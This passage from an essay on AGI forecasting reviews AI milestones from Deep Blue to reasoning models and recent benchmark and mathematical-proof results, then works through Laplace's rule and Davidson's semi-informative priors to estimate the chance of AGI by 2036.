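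IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is nearly the opposite case. It examined about 200 million positions a second, scored them with a formula that engineers had tuned by hand, and used a method from the 1950s to skip lines of play that could not affect its choice of move. It was not a jump in ability either, because chess programs had been improving at a fairly steady pace for decades when Deep Blue passed the best human player.

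In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network now known as AlexNet in a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, an enormous gap by the contest's standards. Most of the method was old. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, so it only has to learn once what an edge looks like. Researchers had built such networks since the 1980s. The main differences in 2012 were 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics cards designed for video games.

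DeepMind's AlphaGo has a better claim to being both a new idea and a jump in performance. A typical position in the board game Go allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so Deep Blue's method would have run into the combinatorial explosion that had defeated earlier search programs. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it had to search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The networks learned first from human games and then from games the program played against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Many specialists had expected such a win to take another decade.

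The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, can work out the meaning of an ambiguous word such as "bank" from its context. For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "bank" with the keys of the words around it, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. If "river" gets a large weight, the numbers that represent "bank" shift towards the meaning "side of a river". Earlier language networks mostly read one word at a time, whereas a transformer processes all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do thousands of multiplications in parallel. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, it beat the previous best system by only about two points on a hundred-point scale, too small a gain to stand out as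 a sudden jump in 2017.

Large language models are transformers that developers train to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in huge amounts of text. Between 2018 and 2020 OpenAI made its models more than a thousand times larger while changing the design very little. Prediction error fell smoothly as the models grew. Surprisingly, the largest model, GPT-3, could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, without further training. This was certainly a discovery about what an existing method could do, but whether it was also a new idea is debatable.

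Reasoning models add a stage of reinforcement learning to training. The first prominent one was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. The model writes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. Over many rounds, the model starts to produce longer workings, try alternatives and correct its mistakes. AlphaGo had already learned from wins and losses, but applying reinforcement learning in this way to a general language model at this scale was new.

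If a breakthrough is a new idea or a jump in ability, seventy years of AI research have produced several, though none of these seven cases is AGI or has so far transformed the economy. Five of the seven date from 2012 or later, although hindsight probably makes recent advances look bigger than they are.

### The AI effect

Many people discount this list because of what researchers call the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with the saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. By that definition, the record could never contain a breakthrough, because every success would stop counting as soon as it happened.

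People are sometimes right to stop counting an achievement as a breakthrough in AI once a machine has managed it. A person who can multiply ten-digit numbers in her head is probably good at mathematics, but a pocket calculator is not. Chess skill was similarly a poor proxy for general intelligence in machines. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) makes a similar point about modern tests, which researchers historically designed to compare methods for practical applications, not to measure general cognitive ability.

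One way to tell whether someone is discounting an AI achievement fairly or making an excuse is to check what people said before it happened. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, calling the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, a special-purpose feat that did not generalise to much else. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, so although his comparison resembles the AI effect, it at least partly reflects a view he held beforehand.

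### How much came from ideas and how much from scale

A sceptic might accept all these milestones and still say that recent progress is mostly the purchase of more computers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much of it was. Most tests are informative only for a year or two, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. They therefore placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale:

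score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with ability. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 has an estimated ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

To separate methods from computation, they assumed that ability depends on the amount of training computation, F:

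C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain from extra computation and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168 across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

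On these figures, about 0.3 of the yearly gain of 0.55 would have come without extra computation, so better methods account for slightly more than half of the progress. But the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, and the gain at fixed computation could be from 0.1 to 0.5, so better methods might explain from a fifth to nine-tenths of the progress.

The estimate of b includes better training data, and a hundred small improvements could raise it as much as one great idea, so methods can improve without a breakthrough. The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. The transformer mattered largely because it made extra computation worth buying. The progress from an invention like that can't be divided between the idea and the scale, because the gain from each depended on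 the other.

The same data allow a rough test for a sudden jump. The yearly improvement of the best models rose from 0.352 to 0.689 around April 2024, a factor of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set. The test is far from conclusive, since it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average on synthetic data with no acceleration. The estimated date also falls several months before the release of o1. But every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and a forecast based on the trend as of September 2024 would have been slightly too low.

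### What the newest results show

Since then, scores have risen quickly on tests designed to resist memorisation. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. François Chollet and colleagues reported a best AI score of 3.0% when they introduced the test in May 2025. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series.

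Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in small interactive environments without stating the rules or the goal. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That run used the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and lets it keep notes. With a harness that used OpenAI's own technology, the same model scored 99.9% and needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. So 37 points depended on the surrounding software. ARC Prize's organisers add that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the puzzles, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic.

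METR measures progress by a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually half. METR warns in the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. No model reached the required standard on open-ended work that depends on judgement.

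The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in a real job. METR needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this requirement favors tidy work. OpenAI's figures on its own research support him. Its agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language report. An AI could therefore have a week-long horizon on METR's tasks and still fail at more than half of the half-day jobs in an actual laboratory. But the two percentages were 23% and 13% in March, so performance on messy work is rising fast too. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models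 improved, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

Mathematics has produced the most striking results and some of the most careful checking. As recently as October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had only found existing solutions in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concludes that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper.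 Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, or roughly eleven for each group, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. The results that have survived checking are therefore better evidence of ability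 than the number of manuscripts.

One later result did pass an outside review. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists confirmed on 10 November that the Lean code proves the right statement, though they did not claim to understand the 1,147-page written proof. The proof covers only the first half of a Millennium Prize problem, and it builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the model did a huge amount of skilled work using an approach that a person had already found.

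The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17 million lines of Lean code, has had the most thorough verification. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled it, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs checked the steps. It is much less clear how new its ideas are. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps he does not yet fully understand. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people prize such problems because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between fields, according to Understanding AI's *An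 Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Nobody has yet extracted enough from the code to say whether it contains either. Forshaw's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026) reports that the body that awards the Millennium Prizes had not decided by early December whether such a proof qualifies.

### Whether AGI needs another breakthrough

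Several prominent researchers accept that AI has advanced but think that current methods will not lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, who developed early convolutional networks, argues from AI's difficulties in the physical world. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that, two days after the Riemann announcement, he pointed out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere despite billions of hours of training data. He thinks AI needs to plan using "world models", which learn to make abstract predictions about the consequences of actions.

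LeCun has also argued that language models go wrong because their errors accumulate. If each word has a probability *e* of making an answer wrong, an answer of *n* words is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a thousand-word answer is right 37% of the time, and a five-thousand-word answer less than 1%. The calculation assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. Reasoning models can correct earlier steps, and a proof checker can reject bad ones, so even a proof of 17 million lines can be right.

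His point about driving is harder to answer. Readers replied that the teenager has had 17 years of training and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. Both are true, but those 17 years did not include billions of hours at the wheel, and current systems seem to need far more practice than people to learn a physical skill. This gap matters much more for HLMI than for AGI, which does not require physical work.

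Marcus's objection is about reliability. He has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic systems, which manipulate explicit rules, because networks alone make unpredictable mistakes on unfamiliar cases. He points out that the Riemann proof depended on months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, on Lean, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already translated into Lean. Biology and business have nothing comparable, so a model's answers in those fields cannot be checked as easily.

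An experiment by Case and Danger in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* gives his view some support. Their symbolic program, which uses no neural network, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny cost. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, and they conclude the combination does better than either part. Large commercial models score far higher, but at much greater expense.

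The best reply to Marcus is that a language model working with Lean already combines neural and symbolic methods. If that is the missing ingredient, developers have it, and the open question is how far it extends beyond subjects where answers can be checked easily and with certainty. The unevenness he expects does appear in the data. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch AI's index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind a rival's 167. But software is also easy to test, so a lack of verification can't fully explain this gap.

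Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defined in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. A system that has practised on millions of examples may therefore be very skilled and still learn slowly. Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that, in a 2024 podcast, Chollet described language models as a dead end and said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. The strongest reply is now the scores on Chollet's own tests. A defender could answer that reasoning models explore possible solutions while they work, which the language models of 2024 mostly did not, so the field has since made the breakthrough he was asking for. That would mean he was right that a breakthrough was needed, but it would not support expecting a long delay.

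AGI could be near even if it requires another breakthrough. Reasoning models went from their first prominent release to proofs of famous conjectures in about two years. The next necessary idea could take thirty years to find, or someone could already have published it, as Google researchers had published the transformer three years before GPT-3.

Some results would settle parts of this dispute. LeCun would be wrong about current methods if a robot running on them learned an unfamiliar household job with about as much practice as a person needs. Marcus would be wrong if systems built with current methods made a series of major discoveries, with little human guidance, in a field such as biology, where no program can check the answer. Chollet's 2024 view would lose most of its remaining support if a general model matched people on a new test as soon as it was released, with the standard harness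 and at a similar cost.

People who think current methods are enough should lose confidence if success rates on real work stop rising for several years while computation keeps growing, or if the best models score near zero on each new test. They should also reconsider if a new design learns the same skills from a thousandth of the data. The second half of the Yang–Mills problem is a narrower test, because Witten sees no earlier work for an AI to build on and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". If a model finds a proof soon, it will be much harder to argue that AI systems only complete what people have begun.

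## How much years without success should lower the probability

AI research has made discoveries, but by most accounts it has not built AGI, so a sceptic can still point to the number of years without success. Laplace's rule turns that number into a probability. It comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far.

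### Laplace's rule

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same chance of success, *p*, and that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. From this he derived that after *n* trials without success, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(*n* + 2).

To see why, we can pick a random point on a line from 0 to 1 and call its position *p*. We then pick another random point for every year of research, and count the year as a success if its point lands to the left of *p*, which happens with probability *p*. AI research had 64 failed years from 1957 to 2020, so all 64 of their points lie to the right of *p*, making *p* the leftmost of 65 points. The point for 2021 is equally likely to land in any of the 66 places before, between or after those points. Only the leftmost place is a success, so the chance of success in 2021 is 1/66, or about 1.5%.

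The same reasoning applies to longer periods. For the failures to continue through 2036, *p* must still be the leftmost among 81 points. The probability that a given point is leftmost is 1/81 among 81 points and 1/65 among 65. Dividing the first by the second gives a 65/81, or 80%, chance that the failures continue, so the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

In his full report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson does this calculation but rejects it because of what Laplace's rule implies about 1956. Before any failures, the rule gives a 1/2 chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 10/11 chance, or 91%, within the first ten years. Even Herbert Simon allowed twenty years. Anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed within a decade, but the rule doesn't take such knowledge into account.

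The early predictions also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. Two-year trials lower the chance of AGI in the first decade to 83%, and one-month trials raise it to 99%. The figure for 2036 hardly changes, and is still 20% with monthly trials. But it does depend on the absurdly optimistic 50% for the first year, so a forecaster who lowers that estimate must also lower the 20% for 2036.

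### A lower starting point

Davidson's correction is to let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability. If it is 1/*m*, the next trial after *n* failures succeeds with probability 1/(*n* + *m*). Laplace's rule is the case *m* = 2. Someone who starts at 1/100 is in exactly the position of a follower of Laplace who has already seen 98 failures, so the argument about points on a line still works with *m* − 2 extra points. It gives a simple formula:

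chance of success within *k* more trials = *k*/(*n* + *m* + *k* − 1)

With *n* = 64, *m* = 2 and *k* = 16, this is 16/81, the 20% found above. The table applies the formula to other starting points. Its last column assumes that 2026 also ends without AGI, which makes 70 failures.

| First-trial probability | Any success in 16 years, before any failure | AGI in 2021–2036, after 64 failures | AGI in 2027–2036, after 70 failures |
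|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Sixty-four years of failure cut the Laplacian's estimate by almost four-fifths. They cut the estimate of someone who started at 1/300 by less than one-fifth, and they make almost no difference to someone who started at 1/1000. Failures lower an estimate less when the forecaster expected them. A forecaster who started at 1/2 would have given 64 failures in a row a 1.5% chance, compared with 61% for one who started at 1/100 and 82% for one who started at 1/300.

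The last column is lower than the one before it mainly because it covers ten years instead of sixteen. Over sixteen years from 2027, the forecaster who started at 1/300 would still say 4.2%, because the six extra years without success lower her estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For the next twenty years, the period used earlier to define "near", the four starting points give 22%, 11%, 5.1% and 1.8%.

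Long failure should therefore lower the probability most for people who expected quick success. The enthusiasts of the 1950s should have become much less confident. A sceptic who thinks AGI has a 1% chance of arriving in the next decade may be right, but on this model he can't have got that figure from the seventy years of failure alone. He must have thought from the start that the problem would probably take many centuries, or have evidence besides the number of failures.

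Failure lowers the estimate more for someone who is unsure which first-trial probability to use. Suppose she gives equal weight to 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. After the failures up to 2020, the weight on 1/10 falls from a third to 7%, while the weight on 1/1000 rises to 56%. Her estimate for 2021–2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if she had kept the weights equal.

Years of failure also raise the probability that AGI is impossible. Davidson considers a forecaster who puts this probability at 20% in 1956. If she also gives AGI a 1/300 chance of arriving in the first year, assuming it is possible, the failures raise the probability of impossibility only to 23%. Allowing for impossibility then lowers her estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. If she starts at 1/10 instead, the probability of impossibility rises to 67%, because she would have expected AGI long ago if it were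 possible. Her estimate for 2036 is then 5.9%, lower than the 6.3% she would have reached from 1/100, so beyond a certain point a higher starting chance lowers the current estimate.

A forecaster must separately choose how quickly to learn from failure. In the general version of the formula, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(*m* + *n*/*v*), where a smaller *v* means faster learning. Suppose she starts at 1/100 (*m* = 100) and sees 50 failures (*n* = 50). Her estimate for the next year drops to 1/150 with *v* = 1, the value used so far, to 1/600 with *v* = 0.1, and only to 1/105 with *v* = 10. Davidson thinks a forecaster with *v* = 0.1 overreacts and one with *v* = 10 is too stubborn, and he prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Lowering *v* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the estimate for 2021–2036 from 4.2% to 3.6% for someone who started at 1/300, and from 8.9% to 6.4% for someone who started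 at 1/100.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The answer now depends almost entirely on *m*, which we cannot determine by counting failures. Davidson chose *m* based on how long comparable undertakings took, using the four reference classes described in the first section.

*Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to his report, lists how long past achievements took in the class he weighted most heavily, the goals of serious scientific fields. Physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, but they had built an atom bomb by 1945. Chemists needed 82 years to get from Lavoisier's list of elements to Mendeleev's periodic table. Steam engines were on sale in 1712 but did not supply 80% of America's power until 1860. The average is 78 years, which on its own would suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

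That average is too hopeful because the list contains only successes, and a list drawn up in advance would also have included projects that failed. The supplement therefore reduces the probability by a factor of three, to a conservative estimate of 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of AGI within the first hundred years. AGI may also be harder than anything on the list, especially if it consists of thousands of separate systems for different tasks. Davidson thinks a serious field deserved at least a 5% chance of reaching its goal within fifty years, which gives a lower limit of roughly 1/1000.

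The upper limit comes partly from the rarity of technologies that transform society. AGI would be one such technology, so its chance of arriving in a given year should not exceed the chance that any of them arrives. Two transformations in ten thousand years would suggest 1/5000 a year. But technology improves far faster now than in ancient times, and Davidson assumes that the chance of a transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This raises the figure for 1957 to between 1/130 and 1/40. A sceptic can fairly object that the adjustment multiplies the probability by at least 38, and that two events are far too few to test it. Davidson accepts that the small number of examples makes this reference class less informative.

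He used a third class, exciting technologies now in development, as a check. If a method gives AGI a high probability because a scientific field is working on it, the method should also give high probabilities to other ambitious goals that scientific fields are pursuing. Together, these probabilities might imply more revolutions per decade than anyone has seen. He thought a first-trial probability above 1/100 might imply that many. The data are best for the last class, mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year.

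From this, Davidson chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. Seen from the end of 2020, that range gives a probability of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 9%, with a central estimate of about 4%, before he allows for the growth in researchers and computation.

He concludes that the failures up to 2020 tend to keep the probability of AGI by 2036 below 15% but do not justify a figure below 5%. Under the formula, a forecaster needs *m* = 241 to get exactly 5% after 64 failures. Before any failures, she would have given a sixteen-year period a 6.3% chance, which is already close to 5%. A figure below 5% therefore has to come from a lower starting point or from evidence of another kind.

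### When the difficulty could be ten years or ten thousand

A forecaster who doesn't know even roughly how much work a problem will take may feel unable to name a first-trial probability. She could then use a log-uniform distribution, which spreads her belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the problem is as likely to need 10 to 100 years of work as 100 to 1,000. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt recommended this kind of approach for research problems of unknown difficulty in 2014.

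Suppose AGI needs between 10 and 10,000 years of research, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. After 70 years without success, the remaining range is 70 to 10,000 years, or 2.155 factors of ten (the base-10 logarithm of 10,000/70). The next decade covers 0.058 factors of ten (the logarithm of 80/70), so the chance of success in that decade is 0.058/2.155, or 2.7%. The chance over the next seventy years is 14%.

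The lower end of the range no longer matters once the field has passed it, but the upper end matters a lot. With a maximum of 1,000 years instead of 10,000, the chance of AGI in the next decade is 5.0%, and with a maximum of a million years it is 1.4%. A forecaster who chose this method to avoid guessing how hard AGI is still has to make that guess when she sets the maximum. Davidson recommends log-uniform distributions only to people who have good reason to believe that AGI would very probably exist by a certain time or after a certain amount of effort.

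A Pareto distribution needs no end point. Davidson reports that in 2013 Fallenstein and Mennen applied one to the arrival of AGI, based partly on Laplace's rule. In this model, if a search has lasted some time without success, the chance that it will last at least *c* times as long in total is (1/*c*)^α, where a larger α means that success tends to come sooner. Going from 70 years to 80 multiplies the length by 8/7, so the chance of success in that decade is 1 − 7/8, or 12.5%, if α = 1, and 6.5% if α = 0.5.

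The first figure is close to the 12% from Laplace's rule because, as trials become shorter, Laplace's rule turns into a Pareto distribution with α = 1. The Pareto distribution therefore has the same fault. Only ratios matter in a Pareto distribution, so the chance of success in the second year of a project, after one failed year, equals the chance in the next thirty years after thirty failed ones. With α = 1, both are 50%. Davidson finds this unreasonable near the start, when people already have good grounds to expect a long project. His own formula also approaches a Pareto distribution, but only after the failures greatly outnumber *m*, and here there are 70 failures and *m* = 300.

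### "Seventy years so far, so about seventy more"

People often estimate how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted already. For AI, this gives about seventy more years without AGI, which is right only if *m* is small compared with 70. The chance of success reaches one half when *k* = *n* + *m* − 1, so after 70 years of failure, the halfway point is another 71 years away if *m* = 2, 169 if *m* = 100, and 369 if *m* = 300.

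Davidson's example is a new building. It has stood for a month, and somebody guesses that it will stand for about another month. The guess is silly because most buildings last for decades, and the month adds almost nothing to that knowledge. But suppose someone expected a building to last fifty years and it has stood for five hundred. The original expectation is now a poor guide, and the building's age is most of the useful evidence. Another five hundred years is then a sensible guess for the halfway point. (It is not an average. Under Laplace's rule the average further wait is infinite, because very long waits keep enough probability.)

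AI research is like the old building only for someone who expected AGI within a few years of 1956. That person should now estimate seventy more years. Someone who was cautious in 1956 should estimate a longer wait, if she is relying only on the number of years. But counting years treats 1960, when very few people worked on AI, as equal to 2026. A forecaster who counts effort instead would get a different answer.

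### Whether research years are like trials

The most obvious objection to all these formulas is that research isn't like repeated throws of a die. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were, because each decade's work depended on the work before it. Yet Davidson's basic model gives the first year a higher chance of success than any other. Two of his academic reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, questioned his assumption that the trials are independent.

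Part of his reply is a sequential model, in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Each step has its own unknown difficulty, and researchers can complete at most one a year. He set the chance of AGI within the first hundred years to be the same as before and simulated the model. With ten steps, the yearly chance starts close to zero and climbs, passing the simple model's after about fifty years. From then on, the two stay within a factor of two of each other.

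They agree because the sequential model includes no information about how many steps the researchers have completed, and after fifty years perhaps only one is left. A related model, in which the steps can happen in any order, makes AGI by 2036 slightly more likely. For someone who started at 1/300, the estimate rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two steps and to 6.9% with a hundred. Since the total for the century is fixed, any probability removed from the early years must move to later ones.

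A sceptic can get a much lower probability by claiming to know that several steps remain. Suppose researchers have been trying to complete each step since 1956, and Laplace's rule applies to each separately. One remaining step gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Two independent steps give 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and three give 0.8%. Even so, three steps leave a 22% chance of AGI by 2120.

This argument is much more powerful than the bare count of years, but its premises are demanding. The steps have to be independent, so that success at one gives no evidence about the others. If researchers had completed 997 steps out of a thousand, the calculation would treat the last three as if none of the others had been completed. The sceptic also needs to know which steps are missing, which requires the kind of claim about the state of the technology that counting years was supposed to avoid.

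In reply to Hájek and Strasser's objection, Davidson also argues that a forecaster can start the count later, once AGI had become a realistic possibility, and that the exact shape of the distribution matters less than the inputs. He expects any reasonable alternative distribution with the same inputs to change the result by less than a factor of two. He admits his argument for this is not conclusive, and he tested only a few alternatives.

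### The choice of starting date

Davidson counts failures from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, but other start dates are defensible. Around 1650, philosophers tried to represent reasoning with symbols. The first general-purpose digital computer dates from 1945, and by around 2000 a billion dollars could buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain may use. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the probability of AGI in 2021–2036 from 8.9% to 12%, while starting in 1650 lowers it to 3.3%. The start date matters less with a first-trial probability of 1/300, which gives 4.2% starting in 1956, 4.8% starting in 2000 and 2.3% starting in 1650.

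A year in the Bronze Age did not bring anyone as close to AGI as a year in the 1990s did, so Davidson weights each year by the technological progress made in it. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as only about 139 modern years, and his central estimate is 3.1%. If every year since 5000 BC counted equally as a failed trial, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since society began, the probability would fall to 0.2%, however optimistic the starting point.

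One could instead count only the last fifteen years or so. Starting with AlexNet's victory in 2012 gives 14 failures by the end of 2026, not 70. This raises the probability of success in the next ten years from 5.6% to 8.1% if the first-year probability was 1/100, from 2.6% to 3.1% if it was 1/300, and from 12% to 40% if it was 1/2, as in Laplace's rule. The starting date, like the failures themselves, therefore makes a big difference only if the initial probability was high.

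### How subjective the reference classes are

The choice of reference classes has a much larger effect. Davidson considers all his arguments for particular first-trial probabilities fairly weak, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. He would find it hard to justify anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50, but even between those limits the chance of AGI by 2036 ranges from 0.5% to 12%. His reviewers proposed other classes, such as hard business problems and the gap between the conception of a technology and its first working version. One suggested example of such a gap is the century or so between Charles Babbage and Alan Turing in the development of the computer. If that were typical, it would suggest a probability of 1/100, the top of his range.

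Davidson argues that a few imperfect comparisons are better than none, because a forecaster who makes none ends up with something like Laplace's 50%. That is a good reason to use reference classes, but not to trust the particular numbers. The judgements are also too coarse to distinguish between similar goals. HLMI is harder than AGI, but a forecaster who asked how often scientific fields achieve their ambitions would probably choose about the same figure for both.

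One might also object that the method would give a substantial probability to anything people have wanted for long enough, such as the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs for the stone would be different, because no serious scientific field is trying to make it, people have failed to find it for many centuries, and it may well be impossible. Human brains, by contrast, show that general intelligence can exist, though not that a machine can have it.

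### What the count of years leaves out

The method's most serious limitation is that it ignores what AI systems can do. Davidson intended this, and he says that people who trust evidence about current systems should rely less on his results. A count of past failures adds little when more direct evidence is available, as it would be if Apple had already announced the date of the next iPhone.

In his report, evidence about current systems mainly lowered the short-term probabilities, because AI was so far from AGI that he thought one could perhaps rule out AGI in the next few years. Ruling it out before the end of 2025 reduced his overall estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Both figures allow for growing research effort. The remarkably steady growth of American income per person over 150 years is also some reason to doubt that a technology will soon transform the economy.

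The Riemann hypothesis shows how a forecast based only on years without success can leave out an important change. At the start of 2026, mathematicians had failed to prove it for 166 full years, so Laplace's rule gave that year a chance of 1/168, or 0.6%. Notable conjectures are resolved at about the same average yearly rate. Neither figure takes into account how quickly AI was improving at mathematics. A forecaster who had followed that progress would have had good reason to go above 0.6%, although one success chosen in hindsight can't show that the method is badly calibrated, and plenty of old conjectures are still open.

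Bayes' theorem shows how much the capabilities of today's systems could change the probability of AGI. Suppose Anna and Ben both start with a first-year probability of 1/300, so after 70 years without success they give AGI a 2.6% chance of arriving by 2036, or odds of 10 to 369. Anna thinks systems as capable as today's were 20 times as likely to exist by now if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her odds become 200 to 369, and her probability rises to 35%. Ben agrees with LeCun that current methods will not lead to AGI, so he would expect impressive systems in either case. He puts the ratio at 2, and his probability rises only to 5%.

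These ratios are invented. Anna and Ben agree completely about the seventy years, but their disagreement about today's systems leaves their estimates almost a factor of seven apart. For comparison, moving from one end of Davidson's preferred range to the other, from 1/1000 to 1/100, changes the probability for 2027–2036 by a factor of six.

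## Counting computing power or researchers instead of years

Counting years gives 1965 and 2025 equal weight as attempts at AGI. In 1965 a typical AI program ran at about a million instructions a second. At that speed, the arithmetic in the largest known training run of 2025 would have taken more than ten trillion years. People who expect AGI soon therefore often reply to the argument from lack of success that the early failures are very little evidence about when AGI will arrive, because nobody could have succeeded on such weak machines.

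Failure to build AGI is evidence about how hard the problem is only if success was possible. If AGI needs a computer about as powerful as a human brain, researchers were certain to fail in 1965 whether the rest of the problem was easy or hard. The likelihood ratio for that year is therefore 1, and a forecaster can leave the year out.

### Moravec's thirty lost years

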